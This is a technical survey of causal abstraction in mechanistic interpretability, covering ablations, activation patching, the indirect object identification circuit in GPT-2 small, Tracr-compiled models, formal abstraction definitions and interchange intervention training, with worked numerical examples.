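# Causal abstraction methods for identifying and isolating circuits in transformers

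## Circuits, ablations and activation swaps

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the parts of a neural network contribute to its outputs. Explanations often take the form of a circuit, a small piece of the network that researchers think is responsible for one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. Causal abstraction is a way to test these explanations. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, treats it as a causal model, and checks whether changes made inside the network have the effects the algorithm predicts. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Some researchers analyse existing models, while others train new ones so that a chosen circuit is present from the start.

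### The transformer as a graph

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer adds to it twice. First an attention block, which consists of several attention heads working in parallel, moves information between positions. Then an MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out normalisation steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give an update rule that amounts to this for layer k:

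aₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = aₖ + MLPₖ(aₖ)

Here hₖ is the residual stream after layer k, and h₀ is the initial encoding of the input. The heads and MLP blocks only add to the stream, so the final vector is h₀ plus all their outputs. The model converts that vector into logits, one raw score for each possible next token.

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues, writing in the online Transformer Circuits Thread, described a block as "reading" the stream by taking a linear projection of it and "writing" to it by adding its result back. The model can therefore be treated as a graph whose nodes are components, usually single attention heads or single MLP blocks. An edge can run from any component to any later one, because the earlier component's output remains in the stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used in much circuit research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total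 of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

A circuit is a subgraph of this graph whose components and connections together account for a behaviour. A component is off-circuit if the hypothesis assigns it no role, whatever it actually does. An off-circuit head may process grammar or punctuation, and may also turn out to matter for the behaviour being studied. A claimed circuit can therefore be wrong because its components compute something other than what the researcher claims, or because components outside it contribute to the behaviour.

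### Why reading activations does not settle the question

The easiest way to study a component is to look at its activations, the numbers it outputs on a given input. In probing, a researcher collects activations for many inputs, labels each input with some property (say, whether a name occurs twice), and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activation. If the classifier does well, the activations contain information about the property, but the rest of the network may not use it, as both Barez and colleagues and *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) point out.

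A probe can recover information from the residual stream that the model does not use. What a head writes in layer 2 stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it, so a probe may well recover it in layer 10 even if nothing in between reads it. Barez and colleagues add two further problems. The probe may pick up a correlated property instead of the intended one, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. A sufficiently flexible probe can also work out the property itself from activations that do not encode it in any useful sense. Researchers can partly control for this second problem by training the same probe on random labels and comparing the two accuracies, but the comparison does not show that the model uses the property. Attention weights, which record how strongly a head draws on each position, are not reliable evidence of use either, since they correlate only weakly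 with causal importance.

Probes are still a reasonable source of hypotheses. Testing those hypotheses requires changing something inside the network.

### Three kinds of ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with another value and letting the rest of the computation proceed. The usual variants differ in the replacement value they use.

Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value inside a network. If a head outputs something close to 5 on every input, later components may depend on that constant offset, and zeroing the head removes the offset along with any information the head carried. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) give this as a likely reason their zero-ablation results were noisy.

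Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This keeps whatever is constant across the set and removes whatever varies, so the choice of reference set determines what the ablation removes.

Resampling ablation replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input, which has the advantage that the replacement is a value the component really produces. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) warns against treating this as a noisier version of mean ablation, because mean ablation inserts an average activation once, whereas resampling inserts many real activations in turn and averages their effects. Suppose a component outputs +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and the next component squares what it receives. With resampling, the next component always outputs 1, as it does in normal operation, so the first component looks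 irrelevant. Mean ablation makes the output 0, which never occurs in normal operation, so the first component looks important.

Another variant uses noise, taking its replacement values from a run on a randomly perturbed input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, report that researchers have not used it much recently, partly because the noise sometimes doesn't corrupt anything. The choice of ablation can change the conclusions researchers draw about a whole circuit.

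### The interchange intervention

An interchange intervention is a more deliberate use of a second input. The base input is the one on which the researcher runs the model, and the source input supplies the replacement. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, write the operation as IntInv(M, base, source, V): the output of model M on the base input when node V takes the value it would have had on the source input. V can also be a set of nodes. In practice there are three runs:

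1. Run the model on the base input and record its output, for comparison.
2. Run it on the source input and save the activation of V.
3. Run it on the base input again, overwrite V with the saved activation, and compute everything downstream of V from there.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with factual recall. The model completes the base prompt, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome" and the source prompt, "The Louvre is in", with "Paris". If overwriting one MLP block raises the logit for "Paris" and lowers the one for "Rome", that block carries information about which landmark the sentence concerns. Usually the result lies between the two outputs.

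The swap can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Both sentences are in English and ask for a location, so a component that tracks the language, or whether the answer is a place, would have much the same activation in both runs and would not be detected. Using an Italian sentence about the Colosseum as the source would reveal the language components but might not affect the recall of the fact. This selectivity is useful because it lets a researcher vary one thing and hold the rest fixed, but it also makes every result depend on the choice of input pairs.

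The direction of the swap also matters. A clean input produces the behaviour, and a corrupted input is an altered version of it. Inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean activation is necessary for the behaviour, while the reverse swap tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy case that these tests can disagree. Suppose component C produces the right output only if A and B both send it the right signal. Corrupting A alone then breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not bring it back, since B is still wrong. If either signal is enough for C, restoring A works, but corrupting A alone has no effect because B still sends the right signal. A single swap with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part.

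Activation swapping has several names in the literature. Heimersheim and Nanda list activation patching, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis alongside interchange intervention, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes some of the same overlaps. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper that describes many interpretability methods in one causal framework, proposes using "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. The names of the two inputs also vary. Heimersheim and Nanda call the base the "destination", while *PatchLens* (2026) calls it the "target".

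Activation patching, resampling ablation and interchange intervention are mechanically almost the same operation and differ mostly in purpose. Researchers usually resample to remove information, and they average over many randomly drawn inputs. For an interchange intervention, they choose a source input that sets a particular new value and predict the resulting output. The terms are not used strictly, however. Some authors also count zero and mean ablation as activation patching, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) prefers the term "interventions" throughout because these methods replace activations rather than remove them.

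### A published circuit: indirect object identification

The standard worked example is indirect object identification (IOI), from Wang and colleagues. The model has to supply the next word of a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these, GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56 between the two logits. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), one of many later papers to reuse the task, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, presumably because it requires the correct name to score above every other token, not just the other name.

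A simple algorithm solves the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that three main groups of heads carry it out. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", attend back to the first, and write a signal that the name has occurred before and where. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the last position, where it keeps the next group from attending to "John". Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The others include heads that detect the repetition by a second route, heads that lower the correct answer's logit, and eight backup name movers, which take over when the regular ones are missing. When the researchers knocked out all three regular name movers, the logit gap fell by only 5%, which is a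 real-model example of the case described above, where either signal is enough.

The circuit contains 18% of the model's heads, but each head belongs to it only at particular token positions, so it covers just 1.1% of the pairs of head and position. To test it, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it and found that 87% of the logit gap remained. They took the averages from sentences with three unrelated names. Averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that some name is repeated, which is much of what the circuit is supposed to compute. They did not ablate the MLP blocks, so the result is about which heads matter when all the MLPs are intact.

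### Tracr: models whose circuit is known in advance

Nobody has an independent record of the true IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, so if two tests disagree about it, researchers can't check which is right. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in *Tracr* by building transformers with circuits they wrote themselves and therefore know.

They start from RASP, a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed in *Thinking Like Transformers* to match what a transformer can do. A RASP program manipulates sequences of the same length as the input. Elementwise operations change each entry separately, as an MLP block does. Two other operations, which together correspond to an attention head, combine entries from different positions. "Select" marks which positions each position should draw on, and "aggregate" averages the values at those positions. For example,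 a program can compute, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". On the input x, a, c, x, an elementwise step first produces 1, 0, 0, 1. A select step then marks, for each position, itself and everything before it, and an aggregate step averages the marked values to give 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr compiles such a program into transformer weights. It traces the program as a graph of operations and determines which values each operation can take. It then translates each operation into an MLP or attention block, assigns the blocks to layers in an order that respects their dependencies, and gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream. Finally, it writes out the weight matrices. For the "x" program, the result has a 14-dimensional residual stream, in which 12 dimensions hold the input and the other two hold the intermediate variable and the answer. The first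 MLP block and the second attention block perform the whole computation. The first attention block and the second MLP block compute nothing and exist only because the architecture alternates the two types. Which components belong to the circuit is therefore known from the compilation.

Tracr models do not closely resemble trained networks. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of their weights and activations are zero, that each feature has its own dimensions, whereas features in trained networks are thought to share them, and that the task uses only a small part of the available activations. A circuit-finding method could do well on such models for reasons that do not apply to trained ones. The approach also works only for tasks that a person can program, and Weiss and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their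 models more natural by using a learned projection to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. Gupta and colleagues note that this does not change the structure, because a component that was entirely zero before compression is still in the model and still zero afterwards.

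## When an algorithm correctly describes a network

Two programs can give the same answer on every input and still work differently inside, so causal abstraction compares an algorithm with a network under interventions as well as by their outputs. The comparison needs a causal model of each and a mapping between the parts of the two models.

### Two causal models and an alignment

A structural causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values and a rule that computes its value from those of certain other variables, its parents. Input variables have no parents, and output variables have no children. Running the model means setting the inputs and applying the rules in order. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant. For example, if S = a + b, setting S to 9 means that S no longer depends on a or b, and any variable computed from S uses 9.

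A transformer is a causal model whose variables are its activations and whose rules follow from its weights. In causal abstraction, it is the low-level model, L. The high-level model, H, is the algorithm a researcher thinks the network follows. H usually has only a few variables, such as "the name that occurs twice".

An alignment Π maps each high-level variable V to the set of network components Π(V) hypothesized to hold its value. Comparing the network with the algorithm also requires a map κ from the network's outputs to the algorithm's, such as choosing the token with the highest logit.

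Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, state the abstraction condition for a high-level model with one intermediate variable V. For every base input b and every source input s,

IntInv(H, b, s, V) = κ(IntInv(L, b, s, Π(V)))

The left side is an interchange intervention on the algorithm, the right side is one on the network, and the two results must be the same. When b and s are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the condition also requires the algorithm and the network to give the same output on every input without intervention.

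Trained networks rarely meet this condition for all pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which they do:

IIA = (1/|X|²) · Σ 1[IntInv(H, b, s, V) = κ(IntInv(L, b, s, Π(V)))]

The sum runs over all pairs (b, s) from the set of inputs X, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With any realistic set of sentences there are too many pairs to try, so researchers estimate IIA from a random sample of pairs.

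### Three ways to add three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the test with a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. The proposed algorithm computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c. Suppose the network has two internal components, L1 and L2, and the alignment places S at L1. The table extends the example to three networks, all of which add correctly.

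| Network | L1 holds | L2 holds | Output | Output on (1, 2, 3) | Same, with L1 taken from (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two additions, a + b first | a + b | c | L1 + L2 | 6 | 12 |
| Two additions, b + c first | a | b + c | L1 + L2 | 6 | 9 |
| One three-input addition | a + b + c | c | L1 | 6 | 15 |

These networks give the same outputs on all ordinary inputs, but the swap distinguishes them. In the algorithm, the swap changes S to 4 + 5 = 9, so the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. Only the first network also outputs 12. In the second, the swap replaces only a, so the output is 4 + 5 = 9. In the third, the swap brings in the source's entire total.

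Some pairs of inputs would not have shown this. If the source is (a′, b′, c′), the algorithm predicts a′ + b′ + c, while the three-input network outputs a′ + b′ + c′. These are equal whenever the source and base have the same last digit. The network that adds b + c first passes whenever they have the same middle digit. There are 1,000 possible three-digit inputs and so a million ordered pairs, of which a tenth share a last digit and a tenth share a middle digit. The first network therefore has an IIA of 100% and the other two have 10%, although all three have perfect accuracy. A researcher who only used sources with the same last digit as the base would wrongly give the three-input network an IIA of 100% as well.

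The proposed algorithm could also be the three-input addition itself, with no intermediate variable. There would then be nothing to swap, and every network that adds correctly would pass the test. *Causal Abstraction* treats purely behavioural tests as this limiting case, in which the high-level model maps an input directly to an output. The test can fail in more ways when the algorithm specifies more intermediate steps.

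Failures can be much less obvious than in the addition example. Geiger and colleagues (2022) describe a small network that computes "x and y" from two hidden units, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

h₁ = 0.45x + 0.05y

h₂ = 0.05x + 0.5y

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1, which is correct for all four inputs. The alignment assigns x to h₁ and y to h₂. Swapping x from the source (true, false) into the base (false, true) gives the algorithm two true values, so it outputs "true". The matching swap of h₁ gives the network 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, for an IIA of 81.25%. They fail because each unit carries a little information about the other variable, and the network needs those small contributions to reach its threshold. The paper uses the example to introduce interchange intervention training, which adjusts a network's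 weights until it passes such swaps.

### More than one intermediate variable

Most algorithms have several intermediate variables. Researchers can test each one separately, using a reduced model that contains only the inputs, that variable and the output. Geiger and colleagues (2021) did this for natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The labels in their dataset come from a tree-shaped algorithm that compares matching words and phrases and combines the results. A version of the language model BERT reached 88.5% accuracy on the hardest test, and the swaps showed that it partly followed the tree. An LSTM, an older type of network, reached 46.3% and showed no sign of following it.

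Testing variables separately does not show that they work properly together. To test that, the researcher has to swap several at once, each from its own source input. *Causal Abstraction* works through a case small enough to check completely. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm computes Y₁ (whether the first pair matches), Y₂ (whether the second pair matches) and then whether Y₁ equals Y₂. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 base-source combinations when one variable is swapped and 531,441 when both are. A network with handcrafted weights passes the test on every combination.

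### Beckers and Halpern's ladder

The swap test grew out of a more general theory. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) gave three increasingly strict definitions of when one causal model is a faithful simplification of another. All three use a function τ that translates a complete state of the low-level model (a value for every variable) into a complete state of the high-level model.

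One of their examples is a referendum. The low-level model contains 99 voters, two advertisements that may sway them, and the total number of yes votes. The high-level model keeps the advertisements. It replaces the individual voters with the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33, and the total with the winning side.

The function τ also determines which low-level interventions match which high-level ones. Two interventions match if τ maps the low-level states compatible with the first onto exactly the high-level states compatible with the second. Fixing all 33 votes in a group so that 20 are in favour matches setting that group's count to 20. Fixing one person's vote has no match, because it restricts the group's count without setting it to a single value.

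The least strict of the three definitions is τ-abstraction. Every high-level state must be the translation of some low-level state, and matching interventions must have matching results:

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

M_L and M_H are the low-level and high-level models, u is a setting of the background conditions, and τ_U translates those conditions. i is a permitted low-level intervention, and ω(i) is the matching high-level intervention. Intervening and then translating must give the same state as translating and then intervening. However, a researcher can satisfy the definition by permitting only a few interventions. Beckers and Halpern found a more serious form of this problem in an earlier definition by Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), under which two unrelated models could each count as a transformation of the other if neither permitted any real intervention.

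Strong abstraction removes this choice by permitting every low-level intervention that has a high-level match and requiring every possible high-level intervention to be the match of one. Beckers and Halpern give an example of a τ-abstraction that is not strong. The low-level model is a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, and the high-level model records the number of black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. Since the halves overlap, making the upper half entirely black puts at least 2,500 black pixels in the left half. No low-level intervention can therefore set the first count and leave the second completely free.

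A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which τ computes each high-level variable only from its own separate group of low-level variables. The referendum model fits this definition once it permits enough interventions. Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most common kind in practice. They also conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive, perhaps under some minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, so the conjecture can hold only if those conditions exclude them.

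### The leftover cell

Constructive abstraction divides a network's neurons or components into non-overlapping cells, with one cell for each high-level variable and a leftover cell for everything else. Beckers and Halpern describe the variables in the leftover cell as "marginalized away", and *Causal Abstraction* calls them "forgotten". When the high-level model describes a circuit, the leftover cell contains the components outside the circuit.

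A component in the leftover cell can still affect the network's output. In a version of the addition network that Geiger and colleagues (2021) write out in full, the leftover neuron has an output weight of zero, so it has no effect. But in the shape-matching network, the leftover cell contains all the neurons between the first hidden layer and the output, and every answer passes through them. They have no counterpart in the algorithm because it computes the answer directly from Y₁ and Y₂.

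Taken literally, strong abstraction is much stricter about leftover components. Setting one of them to a fixed value leaves every high-level state possible, so it matches the empty intervention, which changes nothing. The translated state must then stay the same, so an off-circuit component could not affect the output at all. Beckers and Halpern reject one of their own examples for this reason. It translates an object's velocity, height and mass into kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass matches the empty intervention, because some velocity and height can still produce any pair of energies, but it changes the object's actual energies.

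The interchange test imposes no such limit, because it only swaps aligned components. Suppose a researcher tests the first addition network for S alone, so L1 holds S and L2 goes into the leftover cell. The IIA is 100%, but replacing L2's value on (1, 2, 3) with its value on (4, 5, 6) changes the output from 6 to 9. This effect is harmless, since L2 only passes on c, which the algorithm also uses. But IIA would not distinguish this case from one where a leftover component computes part of what the hypothesis assigns to the circuit.

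### Values that some input produces

Interchange interventions also test fewer values than strong abstraction requires. With digits as inputs, the sum a + b is always a whole number from 0 to 18, so a swap never sets L1 to 3.5 or 40, although the neuron could hold either value. Beckers and Halpern require a translation for every low-level state, so 3.5 would have to translate to some sum, and the network would have to behave as if L1 held that sum. *Causal Abstraction* instead leaves the translation undefined for activations that no input produces.

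The inputs determine the translation for activations that occur. If an input makes the algorithm's S equal to 9, then the activation at L1 on that input translates to 9. But in the network that adds b + c first, L1 holds only a, so (1, 2, 3) and (1, 5, 3) produce the same activation even though their sums a + b are 3 and 6. L1 therefore can't be translated into S, and the abstraction fails for that alignment.

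In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) use category theory to put the two kinds of test in the same form. Their constructive abstraction must hold for arbitrary values of the aligned components. Their interchange abstraction is the same condition, restricted to values that those components take on some input. They add this restriction because researchers may be unable to check arbitrary values in practice. Some papers use these names more loosely. Geiger and colleagues (2022), for example, call their swap condition constructive abstraction in Beckers and Halpern's sense, although it covers only values that inputs produce.

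The restriction is reasonable if the aim is to explain how a network handles its normal inputs, since behaviour at L1 = 40 is irrelevant to adding digits. But it does not keep the whole network in a normal state. In the "x and y" network, each activation in the failed swap occurs on some input, although no input produces 0.45 and 0.5 together.

### The case for a common foundation

*Causal Abstraction* argues that this theory should be the foundation of mechanistic interpretability. A network's weights and activation functions give a complete causal account of it, but people cannot understand that account. A simple algorithm is easy to understand but may have nothing to do with what happens inside the network. The paper therefore proposes abstraction as a precise criterion for when the simple account is faithful to the detailed one. It also points out that researchers can measure and change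 every activation in a network exactly, which nobody can do for a brain or an economy, so they can test claims about networks much more strictly.

Another argument for causal abstraction is that existing methods already fit the framework. Activation patching, ablation, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders (which break activations down into many separate features) and activation steering can all be expressed as claims about a high-level model, often a very small one. An ablation study, for example, corresponds to a model with three variables, two of which affect the third. Any alignment also breaks down into three steps: dropping the leftover variables, merging each remaining group of variables into one, and combining activation values that mean the same thing.

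Causal abstraction provides a shared vocabulary that makes results easier to compare. If one study finds that a circuit preserves a behaviour under ablation, and another swaps an intermediate value and correctly predicts the new output, researchers can use the framework to see that the second study tested a more detailed claim. The framework does not strengthen the first study's evidence or provide the high-level model, which researchers still have to devise.

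### What it means to implement an algorithm

Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a particular computation. An early answer was that the system's states must correspond to the computation's states and change in step with them. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that such correspondences are too easy to find. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must also have the right causal relations to one another. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal abstraction to make this reply precise.

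On their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after a translation, which is a reversible re-description of the system in new variables. Translation is necessary because trained networks tend to spread a variable across many neurons. When researchers trained a network on the matching task with two pairs, they could not align the algorithm's variables with separate sets of neurons, but rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer made the alignment work.

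Translation can also make the account too permissive, as the three-input addition network shows. Its L1 holds a + b + c and its L2 holds c. Let P = L1 − L2 and Q = L2. Then P equals a + b, and the output equals P + Q. If P is taken from (4, 5, 6), it becomes 9 while Q stays at 3, so the output is 12, the same as in the algorithm with two additions. In these variables the network matches the algorithm on every swap, even though it adds all three numbers at once and its output doesn't depend on L2.

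Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a logic circuit with the same peculiarity and accept that many people would deny that it implements the algorithm. They are inclined to say that it does, because the translated variables give full control over the system's behaviour. They think the intuition against this is really about what makes a good explanation. Their definition leaves open which translations to allow. That choice matters a great deal because, without any limit, nearly any network that solves a task would implement every algorithm for it.

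On this account, part of a network must meet three conditions to represent a property: it must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to get the property wrong. A probe can establish the first condition, while a successful swap is also evidence of the second. The third causes a difficulty when IIA is below 100%. If a network wrongly treats one pair of shapes as matching, a researcher could add that mistake to the algorithm and get a perfect fit. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, the researcher has to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well.

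They prefer algorithms that help predict how a network will behave on new inputs. If a child sorts pairs of shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the same procedure should work for pairs of arrows. An algorithm that matches a network only through a contrived translation gives little reason to expect that it will also match on new inputs. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear translations and found that locating an algorithm's variables in a model helped predict the model's behaviour on new variants of a task.

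## Training a network to follow a given algorithm

Swapping activations between inputs tests whether a trained network behaves as an algorithm predicts. In 2022, Geiger and colleagues turned this test into a training method called interchange intervention training (IIT). A researcher chooses the algorithm, decides which part of the network should hold each of its variables, and then trains the weights until the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts.

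### One training step

A training step takes one high-level variable V, a base input and a source input.

1. Run the algorithm on the source input and note the value of V. Run it on the base input with V set to that value. The result is the training label.
2. Run the network on the source input and save the activations of Π(V), the components aligned with V.
3. Run the network on the base input, overwriting Π(V) with the saved activations.
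4. Compare the network's logits with the label, backpropagate the error and update the weights.

The label is often the wrong answer for both inputs. In the three-digit addition example, with (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, swapping in the source's value of a + b gives the label 9 + 3 = 12, although the two inputs sum to 6 and 15. To produce such labels consistently, the network has to take a + b from the aligned components and c from somewhere else.

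For a high-level model H with one intermediate variable, and a network L_θ with weights θ, the quantity to minimise is

Σ Loss( IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(L_θ, b, s, Π(V)) )

The sum runs over all pairs of base b and source s, though in practice researchers draw random batches of pairs. Loss is a training loss such as cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the label a high probability. The formula omits the output map κ from the abstraction condition because the loss is computed directly from the logits. Choosing the top-scoring answer first would leave no gradient to follow. If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own sum. No term involves swapping a component outside the alignment, so IIT does not penalise what those components do.

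Researchers usually add the normal task loss. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the two losses equal weight. The choice of base and source pairs also matters. If both inputs give V the same value, the swap should change nothing, and the network can produce the right output without using V. In one experiment, Geiger and colleagues therefore drew 20 sources for each base and tried to ensure that the swap would have an effect for ten of them. In another, they found that the way they formed pairs affected performance, but left the reasons for later work.

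### Why the gradient splits

Backpropagation starts at the output and works towards the input, calculating how much each weight contributed to the error. In an IIT step it reaches a point where some activations came from the source run and the rest from the base run. Call the aligned activations z and the others u. The output then depends on z(s) and u(b), and for a weight θ in a layer below the swap the chain rule gives

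∂Loss/∂θ = (∂Loss/∂z) · (∂z(s)/∂θ) + (∂Loss/∂u) · (∂u(b)/∂θ)

Both runs use the same weights, so an early layer can receive the sum of a gradient from each. The gradient through the source run trains the layer to compute V and deliver it to the chosen location, while the gradient through the base run trains it to supply whatever else the algorithm needs. Weights above the swap receive a gradient only from the base run, because nothing in the source run after the copied activations affects the output. The base input's original value of z receives no gradient because the swap overwrote it.

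This works only if the software treats the saved activation as the result of a calculation. If it stored the activation as a constant, the first term would be zero, and that swap could not train the aligned components to compute anything.

### The conjunction network

The small network for "x and y" is simple enough to follow through a complete update. Its hidden units have weights W₁ = [0.45, 0.05] and W₂ = [0.05, 0.5], its output weights are [1, 1] and its bias is −1. It outputs "true" when the score h₁ + h₂ − 1 is above zero. The scores are 0.05 for (true, true), −0.5 for (true, false), −0.45 for (false, true) and −1 for (false, false), so the network classifies all four inputs correctly.

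There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, which gives 32 swaps. In the failing swap described earlier, h₁ comes from (true, false) and h₂ from (false, true). The score is 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, so the network outputs "false" although the algorithm outputs "true".

The table gives all four combinations for which the algorithm answers "true", with the network's score before and after one IIT update.

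| Input supplying h₁ | Input supplying h₂ | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (true, true) | (true, true) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| (true, true) | (false, true) | 0 | 0.18 |
| (true, false) | (true, true) | 0 | 0.18 |
| (true, false) | (false, true) | −0.05 | 0.13 |

Before the update, only the first row has a score above zero. Each row corresponds to two swaps, since either h₁ or h₂ can come from the source, so the other rows account for the six failures and the IIA of 81.25%. Four of the six failures are exact ties at zero. If the network answered "true" on ties, its IIA would be 93.75%, but the row at −0.05 would still fail.

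Geiger and colleagues apply one update, using the swap in the last row with the label "true". Afterwards W₁ = [0.5012, 0.05], W₂ = [0.05, 0.5512], the bias is −0.9488 and the output weights are [1.0231, 1.0256]. These numbers match one step of gradient descent on a logistic loss with a learning rate of 0.1. A score of −0.05 gives "true" a probability of 0.4875, so the error is 0.5125, and a tenth of that is about 0.051. The weight from x to h₁ rises by this amount because x was true in the source, and the weight from y to h₂ does too because y was true in the base. The other two hidden weights do not change because their inputs were zero. W₁ is updated only through the source run and W₂ only through the base run, since the network is too small for any weight to receive both corrections.

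The new score for the trained swap is 1.0231 × 0.5012 + 1.0256 × 0.5512 − 0.9488, or about 0.13. This also fixes the other failures. The last row has the lowest score in the table because it lacks both small contributions, the 0.05 from y in h₁ and the 0.05 from x in h₂. The other rows have at least one of them, so their scores are higher. Among swaps that should give "false", the highest score is now about −0.28. All 32 swaps now give the correct output, so IIA is 100%.

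However, the two small weights are still 0.05, so each hidden unit carries as much information about the other variable as it did before. The network can now reach the threshold without that information. Perfect IIA therefore does not show that a component holds only its assigned variable.

### What zero loss implies

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the IIT loss is zero, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. They assume a loss function that is never negative and equals zero only when the network's answer, after applying κ, is the label. The IIT loss is a sum of these non-negative terms, so it is zero only if every term is zero. The network's answer then equals the algorithm's for every base and source, which is the abstraction condition.

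The converse is false, because a network can satisfy the condition without reaching zero loss. After the update, the conjunction network meets the condition on every swap, but its loss on the trained swap has only fallen from about 0.72 to 0.63. A correct answer requires only a score on the right side of zero, while the logistic loss keeps falling as the score moves further in that direction and never reaches zero for a finite score. Geiger and colleagues regard it as an advantage that the condition does not require zero loss, since they do not expect zero loss in practice.

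The theorem rarely applies directly to a trained network, because cross-entropy loss is never exactly zero and a low average loss over a sample of pairs is compatible with failures on other pairs. After IIT, the usual evidence that the network follows the algorithm is its IIA on held-out inputs.

The guarantee also covers only swaps of one variable from one source, not the combined swaps that Lorenz and Tull include among their interchange queries.

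### The 2022 experiments

Geiger and colleagues tested IIT on an image classifier, a navigation model and a sentence classifier. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. None involved a circuit inside a decoder-only language model such as GPT-2, and the alignments used regions or slices of a layer instead of individual heads and MLP blocks.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* compares IIT with standard training and with two other methods that use the same algorithm. Multi-task training adds a linear classifier that predicts the algorithm's variable V from the aligned activations, and trains the network to reduce that classifier's errors, so the network is in effect trained to make a probe succeed. Data augmentation, which the paper uses for the two classifier networks, swaps parts of the inputs and uses the algorithm to label the results.

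Each MNIST-PVR input is a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit points to the answer, with 0 to 3 selecting the top-right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom-left and 7 to 9 the bottom-right. The training data omits certain digits in certain positions, such as 1, 2 or 3 in the top right, and the test covers those omitted cases. The network was ResNet18, a standard image model. Each of the algorithm's four variables, one per digit, was aligned with the matching quadrant of an early layer.

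| Training method | Test accuracy | IIA, training data | IIA, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Multi-task | 0.00% | 89.35% | 20.50% |
| Data augmentation | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |
| IIT | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
| IIT and multi-task | 96.01% | 99.10% | 96.64% |
| IIT, same-position swaps only | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |

Multi-task training barely changes the IIA, which fits the earlier point that making a value readable to a probe does not make the network use it. Full IIT also swaps activations between positions, because all four variables are digits and so have the same type. Such a swap can move the activation for a 1 from the bottom left to the top right, where the training images never show a 1. Without these swaps (last row), IIT has the highest IIA on the training data but fails almost completely on the test. Data augmentation moves the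 images around in a similar way and gets within about three points of full IIT. Much of the gain in this experiment therefore seems to come from showing the network the missing arrangements, and a smaller part from making the swaps internally.

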